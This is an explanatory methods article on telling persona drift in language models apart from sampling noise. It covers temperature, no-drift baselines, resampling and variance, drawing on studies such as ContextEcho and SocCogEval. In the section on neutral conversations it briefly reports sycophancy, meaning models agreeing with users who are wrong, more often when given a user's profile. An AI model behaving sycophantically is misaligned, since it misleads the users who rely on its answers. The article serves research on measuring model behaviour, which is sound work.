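# Telling persona drift in language models from sampling noise: no-drift baselines and statistical tests

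## Why a model's answers change when its persona has not

Persona drift is a systematic change in a language model's self-description, stated values or manner over the course of a conversation. The persona is the stable pattern of these traits, which a model may show by default or because a prompt assigned it. Researchers look for drift by asking a model the same questions early and late in a long conversation and comparing the answers.

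A model often gives two different replies to the same question, even when nothing has happened in between. A study that counts every difference as drift will therefore find drift almost everywhere. A claim of drift needs a no-drift baseline, which measures how much the answers vary when the supposed cause of drift is absent, and a test of whether the observed change exceeds that baseline. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of identity drift, for the related case of an agent whose operator replaces its underlying model. Under that definition, drift occurs only when the change in behaviour exceeds the "replication variance", which is the variation across independent runs of the same agent.

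### How a model samples an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. A routine called the decoder then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position.

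*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the leading token has a probability of 64 percent. With the same scores, its probability is 87 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 45 percent at 2. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw early in a reply can change the rest of it. For example, a reply that opens with "As an AI" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "I love".

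Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Most software then takes the highest-scoring token every time, but the scores themselves can vary between runs. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, slightly alters the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can be enough to change which one is chosen. Some providers do not let users set the temperature, as *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) records. Lowering the temperature also changes what a study measures. According to Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, it shifts the average score, whereas averaging over many sampled answers leaves the expected score unchanged.

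A model's answers can also stay nearly the same at high temperatures. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) drew 20 answers per item and condition at temperatures from 0 to 2 and found highly stable responses throughout. Temperature can only spread out the model's existing distribution, so it has little effect when nearly all the probability is on one answer. The amount of sampling noise therefore depends on the model and the question, and a researcher has to measure it.

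Sampling alone can often make a model give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a two-option question with A 80 percent of the time and with B otherwise. If it is asked twice, the probability of A then B is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability of B then A is the same. The two answers therefore differ in 32 percent of pairs, even though the model has not changed. If it answered A 99 percent of the time, they would differ in only about 2 percent of pairs.

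Real questionnaires give figures of the same order. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, put human psychological questionnaires to 50 models at a temperature of 1, with one item per request and no conversation history. Three items happened to occur twice with identical prompts. Of the 139 pairs of valid answers, 70.5 percent matched exactly. Averages were much more consistent. For 35 other items that appeared in two questionnaires with the same response scale, the models' average answers in one set correlated at .915 with their averages in the other.

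The noise is also very uneven. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition produced exactly the same score in all 50 independent runs. Yet after nine exchanges of neutral dialogue, scores rose in four of five models. Consistent answers across new conversations therefore don't show that a model's answers will stay consistent during a long one.

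### Probes, checkpoints and the findings so far

A probe is a fixed question about identity, values or traits that researchers ask repeatedly to compare the answers. A checkpoint is a point in the conversation when they ask the probes, for instance after every tenth turn.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced this measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chat model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation to assign a persona. One prompt told the model always to reply in French. In each round, they took the conversation so far, replaced the latest user message with a probe, and had a short program score the reply. For the French prompt, the score was the program's confidence that the reply was in French. They averaged the scores over 200 conversations,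 sampled at a temperature of 1, because a single conversation could not have given a statistically significant result. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model, gradually stopped following its assigned persona and began to take on that of its conversation partner.

Replacing the message also keeps the probe out of the conversation that continues. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this by asking the question in a copy of the session and then discarding the copy.

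In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default persona of three open models by tracking the models' internal activity. This persona is the helpful "Assistant" that developers train chat models to play. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved the models away from it, while coding and writing help mostly did not.

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) assigned seven models personas with different degrees of attention deficit disorder and took measurements at turns 6, 12 and 18. The results depended on the rater. Between turns 6 and 18, the high-intensity personas' self-reports rose by only 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, but other models' ratings of the same personas' conversation fell by 3.5 points.

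Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, gave about 1,200 simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. Only 2 to 7 percent drifted over repeated conversations, but more than half did not express their assigned profile from the start. That is a serious defect in a simulation, but it is not drift, because there was no earlier state to drift from.

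### Where the variation comes from

When an answer at turn 50 differs from the answer at turn 0, at least six things may have contributed.

- Sampling: the decoder drew different tokens from the same probabilities. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put identical prompts to five chatbot configurations twice in immediate succession, every day for 30 days, with a fresh chat each time. Scores for 15 hypothetical reforms, on a scale from 1 to 5, differed between the two runs by 0.21 to 0.43 points on average, depending on the chatbot. (Ordinary chat interfaces also add some variation from routing and tool use, so sampling may not account for all of it.)
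- Wording and order: a paraphrase of the probe, or a different order of the items, shifts the probabilities themselves. Vasilyev reshuffled the items each day. For 40 presidential actions, scored from −5 to +5, answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than answers from the same day. A day's news could hardly account for that, and the new order most likely did.
- Conversation run: a run is one complete conversation generated from start to end. Two runs with the same opening soon diverge, since every reply shapes what follows, and whatever is peculiar to a run can affect all the probes put in it.
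- Session or server: the provider may change the model or its instructions. Vasilyev identified three such changes within the month, which left little or no trace in the interface. On several days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its judgments shifted on exactly those days. A researcher who had collected the early checkpoints before such a change and the late ones after it would have seen something very like drift.
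- Scorer: free-text answers need a rating, and the rater is often another language model with noise of its own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent wordings of the judging instructions on ten questions, with 20 trials each. The wording affected how often the verdict flipped between trials and, for several questions, which verdict won the majority. *JudgeSense* (2026) handles this by comparing each judge's agreement across wordings with its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. A scorer may also become less dependable as a conversation grows. In the experiment of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, a coefficient of agreement among the three rating models fell from .83 at turn 6 to .69 at turn 18.
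- Real drift: the conversation has changed the model's pattern of answering.

The conclusion of a drift study should reflect only real drift, so the other five sources of change have to be equal at both ends of the comparison, or the researchers have to know their size. A person who answers a questionnaire twice remembers the first time, but Wang observes that researchers can draw as many independent answers from a model as they like. Another answer from the same model, with exactly the same context and settings, is called a resample.

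### An invented example and the statistics it needs

Consider an invented study, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A team has 20 probes, each of which asks for a rating from 1 to 5. It generates 12 conversations and pauses each one at six checkpoints (turns 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50). At each checkpoint it samples 5 answers to each probe, using copies of the conversation that it then discards. This produces 20 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 7,200 answers, or 1,200 per checkpoint. The mean score at turn 50 is 0.25 points lower than at turn 0, and the team wants to know whether the persona has drifted.

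The standard deviation describes how far single values typically lie from their mean. In the invented study, one answer to one probe has a sampling standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two independent answers varies more than either answer does, because their squared standard deviations add: √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a gap of one point or more lies at least 1.41 standard deviations from zero, which happens by chance about 16 percent of the time. Among 20 probes, then, about three will show a gap of at least one point between one answer at turn 0 and one at turn 50 even if the model has not changed, so someone who searches the transcripts for striking examples is likely to find some.

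The 16 percent figure is an approximation, and it can be far too low for whole-number ratings. A model that answers 3 half the time and 4 the other half also has a standard deviation of 0.5, but two of its answers will differ by a point half the time.

An average varies less than a single answer. The standard error of an average is its standard deviation across repeats of the whole measurement. For independent answers, it equals the standard deviation of one answer divided by the square root of the number of answers. Suppose the team had run only one conversation and asked each of the 20 probes once at turn 0 and once at turn 50. If sampling were the only source of noise, each average of 20 answers would have a standard error of 0.5/√20 = 0.11, and the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.16.

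A test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true change is zero. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. In the smaller version of the study, a drop of 0.25 would be 1.6 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about .11. A change at least that large, in either direction, would therefore appear in roughly one in nine studies where there was no drift. Researchers usually require a p-value below .05. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. Here it would run from −0.56 to +0.06, which includes both zero and a drop of half a point.

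In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models playing students with attention deficit disorder reported their own symptoms at turns 3, 6 and 9, on a scale from 0 to 36. In the unscripted conversations, scores rose by an estimated 0.03 points per turn (standard error 0.04, p = .366). The researchers rightly concluded that they had detected no drift. The data are compatible with slopes from about −0.05 to 0.11 points per turn, so the result does not show that the slope was exactly zero.

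By averaging all 1,200 answers per checkpoint, the hypothetical team can remove nearly all of its sampling noise, and a drop of 0.25 then looks very large compared with the noise that remains. But resampling more answers within each conversation doesn't reduce the variation between conversation runs. The team has 12 conversations and still has to estimate how much they differ.

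## Choosing the comparison that represents no drift

In the invented study, the mean score fell by 0.25 points between turn 0 and turn 50. To call this drift, the team has to say what the score at turn 50 would have been without it. That figure has to come from a second set of answers, which the same model gives in a context that lacks the supposed cause. The drift score is then

D = S(studied context) − S(comparison context)

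where S is the average score on the same probes. The subtraction removes the influence of everything that the two contexts share. Whatever differs between them stays in D, including differences that the researchers never meant to study.

The choice of comparison can determine whether a study finds drift. Ding and colleagues measured how far long coding sessions move a model away from the usual manner of an assistant, on a scale from 0 to 3. Across their sessions, the shift was 0.68 points compared with an empty context, 0.20 compared with meaningless text of the same length, and about 0.02 compared with real session text in shuffled order. The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. All three figures are correct. A user who moves from a fresh chat to a long session sees the 0.68-point change, but the order of events in the session explains almost none of it.

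### The first checkpoint and the empty context

The easiest comparison to make is with the conversation's own first checkpoint. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating people in long dialogues, asks the simulated client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the interaction begins, and again at set turns. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and scores drift as the distance from the first answer. The model, its instructions and the questions stay the same throughout. But everything after the first checkpoint also affects the score, including the conversation's growing length, its topic, the other speaker's manner and ordinary sampling noise.

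An unusual first answer is especially troublesome because it is the baseline for every later score. If sampling happens to make the score at turn 0 half a point too high, all the later checkpoints will look half a point too low, and the graph will show an early drop that never recovers. Sampling several answers at the first checkpoint makes this less likely.

If the first checkpoint comes before the conversation starts, the baseline is an empty context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a change of belief this way, as the difference between a model's answers to a question with and without accumulated text before it. GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated beliefs on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and 1.7 percent of its answers on political topics after web research.

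These percentages include any answers that would have changed by chance between two empty contexts. Such changes must be rare on the political questions, because the figure there is only 1.7 percent. They may be more common on the moral and safety questions. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which different models often disagree, and GPT-5's own answers to them may also be less stable. Chance is unlikely to explain a figure as high as 54.7 percent, but estimating how much of it to subtract would require a second round of answers in an empty context.

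A long conversation also differs from an empty context in its length, in having a subject, and in containing earlier replies that the model may imitate. Comparing the two can show whether the model behaves differently in long chats than in fresh ones, but it can't by itself show which of these differences is responsible.

### Filler text and the ContextEcho experiment

Researchers can control for length by putting filler text of the same length before the probe. ContextEcho, a benchmark by Ding and colleagues, does this on a large scale. It draws on 57 real sessions donated by volunteers, most of them software work with a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps). The main experiment uses one session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps. The researchers made temporary copies of this session at 12 positions and put the probes to them. They also made a second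 version of each copy, replacing the real text with dummy Latin but keeping the same number of characters (about 30,000) and the same division into turns.

The 25 probes include "Who are you?", "Do you ever get tired?" and a question about the model's favourite programming language. Each model answered each probe once per version and position. A judge model, which did not know which version an answer came from, rated it from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences in the usual way of an assistant scored 3, and one that simply declared a love of Python scored 0. The drift gap at a position is

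Δ = (1/n) Σ [J(filler, p) − J(real, p)]

where the sum runs over the n probes p, and J is the judge's score. A positive gap means that the model sounded less like an assistant after the real session than after the filler.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models from ten organisations, and 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on the five coding probes. On the full set of 25 probes, the gap was smaller for 22 of the 23 models. The largest gap, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single position. Among the 22 models with all 12 positions, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B.

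A gap near zero can mean different things, so anyone who publishes a drift gap should also publish the two averages behind it. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of −0.03 and Claude Opus 4.1 had one of −0.05. Llama scored about 2.6 after both the filler (a page of dummy Latin) and the real session, so it kept the manner of an assistant throughout. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after the filler and 0.93 after the real session, so it already spoke in a personal manner after the filler, and the real session didn't change that.

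Filler of matched length controls for length and turn structure, but real sessions, unlike dummy Latin, are coherent, mostly about programming, and full of replies in one assistant's style. To test whether the particular history mattered, Ding and colleagues also used two comparisons made from real text: session text in shuffled order and text from unrelated sessions. The scores differed from those after the intact session by only 0.018 and 0.013 points, respectively, and both confidence intervals included zero.

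The filler comparison therefore shows that real working sessions, as a kind of text, change how models talk about themselves, but not that a persona weakened as one particular conversation went on, since somebody else's session has about the same effect. The timing also supports this reading. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and it shrank by 0.04 points between the first and last thirds. If the researchers had used that checkpoint as their baseline, they would have concluded that the persona was stable or recovering slightly.

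All 23 models in the comparison were given a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated the responses. For the other 22, the gap may partly reflect imitation of Claude's style. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how each model drifts in its own sessions.

One answer per probe also makes the average at a single position noisy, because with five probes it rests on only five answers. At one late position, DeepSeek V3 had a gap of −1.00, although its average over 12 positions was +0.65. With 25 answers per probe, the gap at that position was +0.44 with one judge model and +0.54 with another. Empty replies from the provider had made the first result worse. A pilot with one answer per probe had also suggested that Haiku 4.5 shifted by 0.60 points at the first step of the session. With five times as many answers, the estimate was 0.24 and its interval included zero. Averages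 over 12 positions are steadier, but a claim about one model at one position needs repeated answers to each probe.

Even with a good comparison context, the scorer must be reliable, because the comparison removes a judge's errors only if they are the same in both contexts. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165 with the main judge, but it ranged from −0.116 to 0.166 across five judges. A gap this small is hard to interpret. Larger differences between models were more consistent across judges, all of which placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5. Newer models also vary widely. In September 2026, the main judge's scores gave a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

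### Factual questions as a control

Another kind of comparison keeps the context and changes the question. Late in the session, Ding and colleagues asked 22 models five factual questions, such as "What is 7 times 8?" and the capital of France. The drift gap was 0.00 for 21 models and −0.20 for DeepSeek V3, again because the provider returned empty output.

This result rules out some uninteresting explanations, namely that the real session made the models generally incoherent or led the judge to mark down every answer that followed it. But factual probes are of little use for measuring noise. A model will answer 56 whatever came before, with almost no room for personal style, so the score stays at the top of the scale. These scores therefore don't show how much the answers about programming languages vary by chance. A more demanding control would be a question unrelated to the persona whose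 answers vary about as much, such as a request to rate the difficulty of a given puzzle.

### Neutral conversations

A neutral conversation has the form of a real exchange but leaves out the factor under study, such as emotional disclosure, persuasion or personal details about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used such a control to study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. They asked 14 models the same questions after different contexts. A profile of the matching user, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised it, even when it was someone else's personality. Long analytical text with no such content lowered it slightly.

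Agreement did not rise with the long neutral text, so length alone was not the cause. An empty context could not have ruled out length. The conversation with the wrong user showed that a matching identity was not the whole cause either.

Whether a topic is neutral is an empirical question, though. Lu and colleagues found that the models' internal activity stayed within the Assistant's range in coding conversations of up to 15 turns, which suggests that coding would be a good choice. But in ContextEcho, the sessions that shifted the answers were mostly coding sessions. The two studies used different conversation lengths, models and measures, so their results need not conflict, but together they show that a topic can be neutral by one measure and not by another. In the simulation of eating disorder patients, a few exchanges of neutral dialogue also raised the scores of most models. Researchers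 who use a neutral conversation should also compare it with an empty context to see whether it shifts the answers by itself.

### Interaction, instructions and writing: the SocCogEval experiment

In a conversation, a model responds to other speakers' words and also writes a great deal itself. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, designed SocCogEval, a test that separates these two influences. They made eight copies of one model, Qwen3-122B in the main experiment, with identical system prompts and settings. The copies talked in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. The budget was for community grants in one scenario, Greenfield, and for a company's transition to AI in the other, Riverton. In some conditions, each copy also received a private brief that favoured certain priorities.

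Every copy filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, both before and after. The researchers added up the absolute changes in the five trait scores, for a possible total of 0 to 20. The averages in the main conditions were as follows.

| Condition | Private brief | Activity over 30 rounds | Runs per scenario | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with brief | yes | talking in pairs | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
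| Solo writing | yes | writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief only | yes | none | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation without brief | no | talking in pairs | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| No brief, no activity | no | none | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

The main contrast compares runs with and without conversation, holding the brief constant. Conversation added 0.917 points in Greenfield (p = .0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = .0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. The p-values come from an exact permutation test, which counts each run of eight copies as one observation because the copies in a run have influenced one another. Thirteen runs can be divided into a group of eight and a group of five in 1,287 ways. In Greenfield, only the actual division gives a difference as large as the one observed, so p is 1/1,287.

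The copies that received only a brief also have scores well above zero, although nothing happened between their two questionnaires. Because the scores use absolute changes, random rises and falls add up instead of cancelling out, even without drift. Zheng and colleagues then gave the saved copies the questionnaire again at temperature zero. The brief-only score fell to exactly zero, and the contrast remained, at 1.227 and 1.094 points.

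In the solo condition, each copy had the same brief and memory system as a copy in conversation and made as many calls to the model, but it had no partner. In every round it reasoned privately about the budget, reconsidered its reasoning and reflected on its preferred division. Solo writing raised the score above the brief-only level by 0.688 points in Greenfield (p = .0159) and 0.713 in Riverton (p = .0079), or 75 and 78 percent of the effect of conversation.

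Answers still changed more after conversation than after solo writing, by 0.230 and 0.200 points, but differences of this size could easily be chance (p = .143 and .392). The experiment is therefore good evidence that 30 rounds of activity change a model's answers on an unrelated questionnaire, but weak evidence that talking to others changes them more than writing alone, even though the paper's title credits social interaction. With so few runs, the researchers could also have missed a real difference. They matched the number of calls but could not match the amount of text, because they had not recorded it for the earlier conversations.

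For measuring the effect of conversation, the better no-drift baseline is the brief-only condition, because it differs from the conversation condition only in lacking conversation. The condition with neither brief nor activity has only three runs per scenario, and its copies changed more than those with a brief. Perhaps a brief steadies the answers, or perhaps these few runs were unusually noisy. In Greenfield, the effect is 0.917 against the brief-only copies but 0.492 (p = .0303) against the three runs with neither. In Riverton, the effect against the runs with neither is 0.646 (p = .0545).

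A condition without interaction can also show that the questionnaire cannot measure drift in a particular model. In further tests, GLM-4.7-Flash changed by 4.15 points between two questionnaires with no conversation in between, while purely random answers would give about 5.67. With that much noise, the effect of a conversation would be very hard to see. For GPT-4.1-mini the baseline was much lower, at 0.39 and 0.70, and conversation added only 0.112 points in one scenario and 0.003 in the other. The size of the effect in the main experiment therefore does not hold for language models in general.

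### The same model without a persona

When a prompt has assigned the persona, the same model without that prompt is a natural comparison. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues consisted of interview questions about the character, and others of everyday requests, such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers also sent the same user messages to each model without a persona. They cut every dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, starting with an empty history, and continued from each point with a personality interview and other tests.

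As the dialogues went on, the characters' measured traits moved away from their intended values and towards those of the model without a persona, especially in the dialogues with everyday requests. Comparing the traits with their values at the first checkpoint would have revealed that they had moved. The no-persona baseline also shows that the models were returning to their default behaviour, rather than becoming erratic or taking on a third character. The wording of the replies supports this, since the number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one had fallen by 41 percent by the last round.

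This baseline can move too. In the dialogues with everyday requests, the quality of answers to general instructions fell in the later rounds both with and without a persona. To isolate the persona's own change, a researcher can subtract the change in the baseline over the same rounds:

(persona late − persona early) − (baseline late − baseline early)

Even then the two histories differ, because each contains the model's own earlier replies, in character or out of it. Convergence is also ambiguous if both versions are moving towards a common style that appears in long conversations. Comparing the late persona answers with both the baseline's first answers and its late ones can help check for this.

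### Matching the comparison to the question

The table pairs research questions with comparisons. Each of them except the factual check needs repeated answers on both sides.

| Research question | Comparison | What it leaves mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Do the answers change in the course of this conversation? | The conversation's own first checkpoint | Length, topic and the partner's manner; any earlier shift stays hidden |
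| Does a long chat behave differently from a fresh one? | Empty context | Length, subject and imitation of earlier replies, all together |
| Does the content matter, apart from length? | Filler with the same length and turn structure | Everything that separates real text from nonsense |
| Does this particular history matter? | Shuffled or unrelated real sessions | In shuffled text, the session's own vocabulary and tone remain in both contexts, so their effect cancels out |
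| Does emotional, persuasive or personal content matter? | Neutral conversation of the same length | Any effect of the neutral topic itself |
| Does a conversation partner matter, apart from the writing? | Solo writing with the same instructions and number of replies | Differences in the amount and content of the text |
| Does an assigned persona fade into the default? | The same model without a persona, at the same checkpoints | Differences between the two sets of earlier replies |
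| Has the model or the scorer failed in general? | Factual probes in the same context | The chance variation of the persona probes, which factual answers do not reveal |

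## Resampling answers and rerunning conversations

Researchers can repeat the answers for such a comparison by resampling them from one fixed transcript or by rerunning the whole conversation from the start. Resampling can show that one particular transcript changed the answers, but researchers need reruns to show that conversations of that kind change them.

### Resampling a frozen transcript

The procedure at each checkpoint is short.

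1. Save everything the model receives at that point, including the system prompt, the turns so far and any tool output. Record the model version and all settings.
2. Add one probe to a copy of the saved transcript, collect the answer and discard the copy.
3. Do this K times for every probe, with identical settings and a new copy each time.
4. Compute the variance of the K answers to each probe, then average the variances over all the probes.

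The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For a probe p with answers y(p,1) to y(p,K) and an average answer ȳ(p), the estimate is

s²(p) = Σ [y(p,k) − ȳ(p)]² / (K − 1)

The divisor is K − 1 because answers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true average. With P probes, the sampling variance of the overall mean score is the average of s²(p) across probes, divided by PK.

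In the invented study, one answer has a sampling standard deviation of 0.5, so the difference between two single answers to the same probe has a standard deviation of 0.71. Averaging five resamples at each end reduces this to √(0.25/5 + 0.25/5) = 0.32. A one-point change on a single probe is then about three standard errors, and chance alone will rarely produce one among 20 probes.

Five answers are enough for a stable average, but they give a poor estimate of the noise. With K answers, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is roughly 1/√(2(K − 1)) of its size, or 35 percent for K = 5. A probe can also look noiseless by luck. If a model departs from its usual answer 5 percent of the time, it will give five identical answers in 77 percent of cases. Averaging the variances across many sets of answers solves most of this problem. The invented study has 240 sets of five answers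 per checkpoint (20 probes in 12 conversations), which reduces the error to about 2 percent.

Averaging each question's variance across the K rounds gives a much more precise estimate than taking the variance of the K round means. In Wang's simulation with 100 coin-flip questions and five rounds, estimates from the round means had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the separate questions. But averaging the separate variances works only if the answers are independent. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, each model filled in three questionnaires in a single reply, where earlier answers can influence later ones. With that design, researchers have to use the variance of the total scores.

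Teams should also choose K before they start. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends fixing the stopping rule in advance. A team that keeps drawing answers until a change looks significant will mistake noise for a real change far too often.

### Caches, seeds and unusable answers

Some software stores replies and reuses them for identical requests. All K answers are then copies of the first and the estimated noise is zero, so researchers have to switch this kind of cache off. Prompt caching, which stores the model's intermediate computations for a long transcript, is mostly harmless because the decoder still samples a new answer each time.

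A seed is the number from which a random number generator starts. Using the same seed K times can produce the same answer K times, so each resample needs its own seed. A fixed seed still doesn't guarantee an exact repeat. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, it controls only the random draws, not the numerical variation in the scores. People who run their own models can control both. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang serving software that accepts a seed for each request, even above temperature zero, and slows the model by about 34 percent on average. Another team could then reproduce all K answers exactly, but the study would need just as many answers because they would still vary from seed to seed.

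Some replies are refusals or contain no rating that a program can read. Plisiecki and colleagues treated these unusable answers as missing, which removed 11 of the 150 pairs from their test of repeated items. That is reasonable for measuring noise, but in a drift study the refusals may be part of the change. Suppose a model always answers "Do you ever get tired?" at turn 0 but refuses three times out of five at turn 50. Averaging the two remaining answers leaves out the most obvious difference, and so does asking again until there are five usable answers. Drift studies should therefore report the rate of unusable answers at each checkpoint as a separate result.

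### Equal numbers of answers in both conditions

K, the number of answers sampled per prompt, should be the same on both sides of a comparison. For a plain average, an unequal K only makes one side noisier, but some scores depend on K itself. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times and divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. A model that returns the same text every time scores 0.03 with 30 runs and 0.20 with five. For that model, comparing 30 early answers with five late ones would suggest a large increase in variety when there was none.

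Nicholson tested two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on everyday writing requests, such as advice on starting a vegetable garden. At a temperature of 0.7, both scored 0.99, so nearly every answer was new. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini scored 0.24, or roughly five to seven distinct texts per prompt, and Llama scored 0.09, or roughly two or three. Nicholson uses the score to approximate the chance that a second request brings a new answer, but the two can differ widely. For example, a model that produces two texts equally often scores 0.07 over 30 runs, yet two of its answers will differ half the time.

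The measure also counts any change in wording, even when the meaning is the same. Ratings leave less room for variation, which is why Plisiecki and colleagues found that 70.5 percent of answers to identical items matched exactly. Still, those single answers correlated at only .550, compared with .915 for the 35-item averages. If the errors are independent, averaging five answers per item on each side of the comparison would raise the correlation from .550 to about .86.

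### Rerunning the conversation

A frozen transcript is one of many that the same opening could have produced. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that occurred more than once in a set of 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. For some questions, the model showed the behaviour under study in one conversation but not in another. This was generally more common in conversations that kept to a consistent topic, although a steady topic might be expected to make answers more alike. Resampling answers within each conversation would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise.

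To combine the two kinds of repetition, write the change measured in conversation run i and resample k as

y(i,k) = μ + r(i) + e(i,k)

Here μ is the average change over all conversations of this kind, r(i) is the amount by which run i differs from that average, and e(i,k) is sampling noise. Call the variances of the last two terms σ_run² and σ_sample². All K resamples within a run share the same r(i), so averaging them reduces only the sampling noise, and the average for one run has a variance of σ_run² + σ_sample²/K. Averaging over n independent runs divides both parts by n:

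variance of the mean = σ_run²/n + σ_sample²/(nK)

As K grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first does not change.

In the invented study, one resample consists of all 20 probes at both turn 0 and turn 50, so the change it measures has a sampling variance of 2 × 0.25/20 = 0.025. Suppose the average changes in the 12 conversations have a variance of 0.095. Each average is over 5 resamples, so sampling noise accounts for 0.025/5 = 0.005 of this. Subtracting it leaves σ_run² = 0.09, so the true changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 across conversations. The table shows the expected results for other designs.

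| Conversation runs (n) | Resamples per run (K) | σ_run²/n | σ_sample²/(nK) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0021 | 0.098 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.0075 | 0.0004 | 0.089 |
| 12 | 100 | 0.0075 | 0.00002 | 0.087 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.0038 | 0.0002 | 0.063 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.044 |

Going from five resamples to 100 takes 20 times as many answers and lowers the standard error by less than 3 percent. Sixty conversations with one resample each need no more answers than 12 conversations with five, and they halve the standard error, although the team would have to generate 48 more conversations. If a new conversation costs c times as much as another resample, the most efficient choice is

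K = √(c × σ_sample²/σ_run²)

With c = 20, this gives K = 2.4 for the invented study. Estimating sampling noise requires at least two resamples in any case.

The drop of 0.25 points has two standard errors, one for each question the team might ask. To judge whether these 12 transcripts changed the answers, the team needs to account only for sampling noise. That gives a standard error of √0.0004 = 0.02, and the drop is about 12 times as large. The standard error is 0.089 if the team wants to know whether conversations of this kind lower the score. The drop is then 2.8 times the standard error, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.05. This interval is slightly wider than usual because the team estimated the spread from only 12 runs. The result is fairly good evidence of a change, but much weaker than a drop of 12 standard errors would be.

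If the team treated all 60 resamples as independent, it would report a standard error of 0.044, which would be justified only if the answers came from 60 separate conversations. Lin lists treating dependent answers as independent among the common failures in such research.

A simple way to avoid the mistake is to compute one average change per run and test those averages, since their spread already includes both kinds of noise. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* did this in its dialogue experiment, with 20 runs per condition, pairing each run's score after three exchanges with its score after nine. In the four models whose scores rose, the average increase was 0.08 to 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Changes this small could not be detected in a single conversation, because scores typically varied by about 0.2 points between runs.

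Run-to-run variation can look smaller than it is when researchers report it as a percentage of total variance. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' experiments, differences between repeated conversations under identical conditions made up 6.8 percent of the variance in self-reports. But the total includes the deliberate contrast between personas with strong and weak symptoms, which is usually much larger than the difference a drift study looks for.

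### Noise from the choice of questions

Neither kind of repetition deals with the choice of probes. Wang separates the two sources that a fixed set of test questions involves:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

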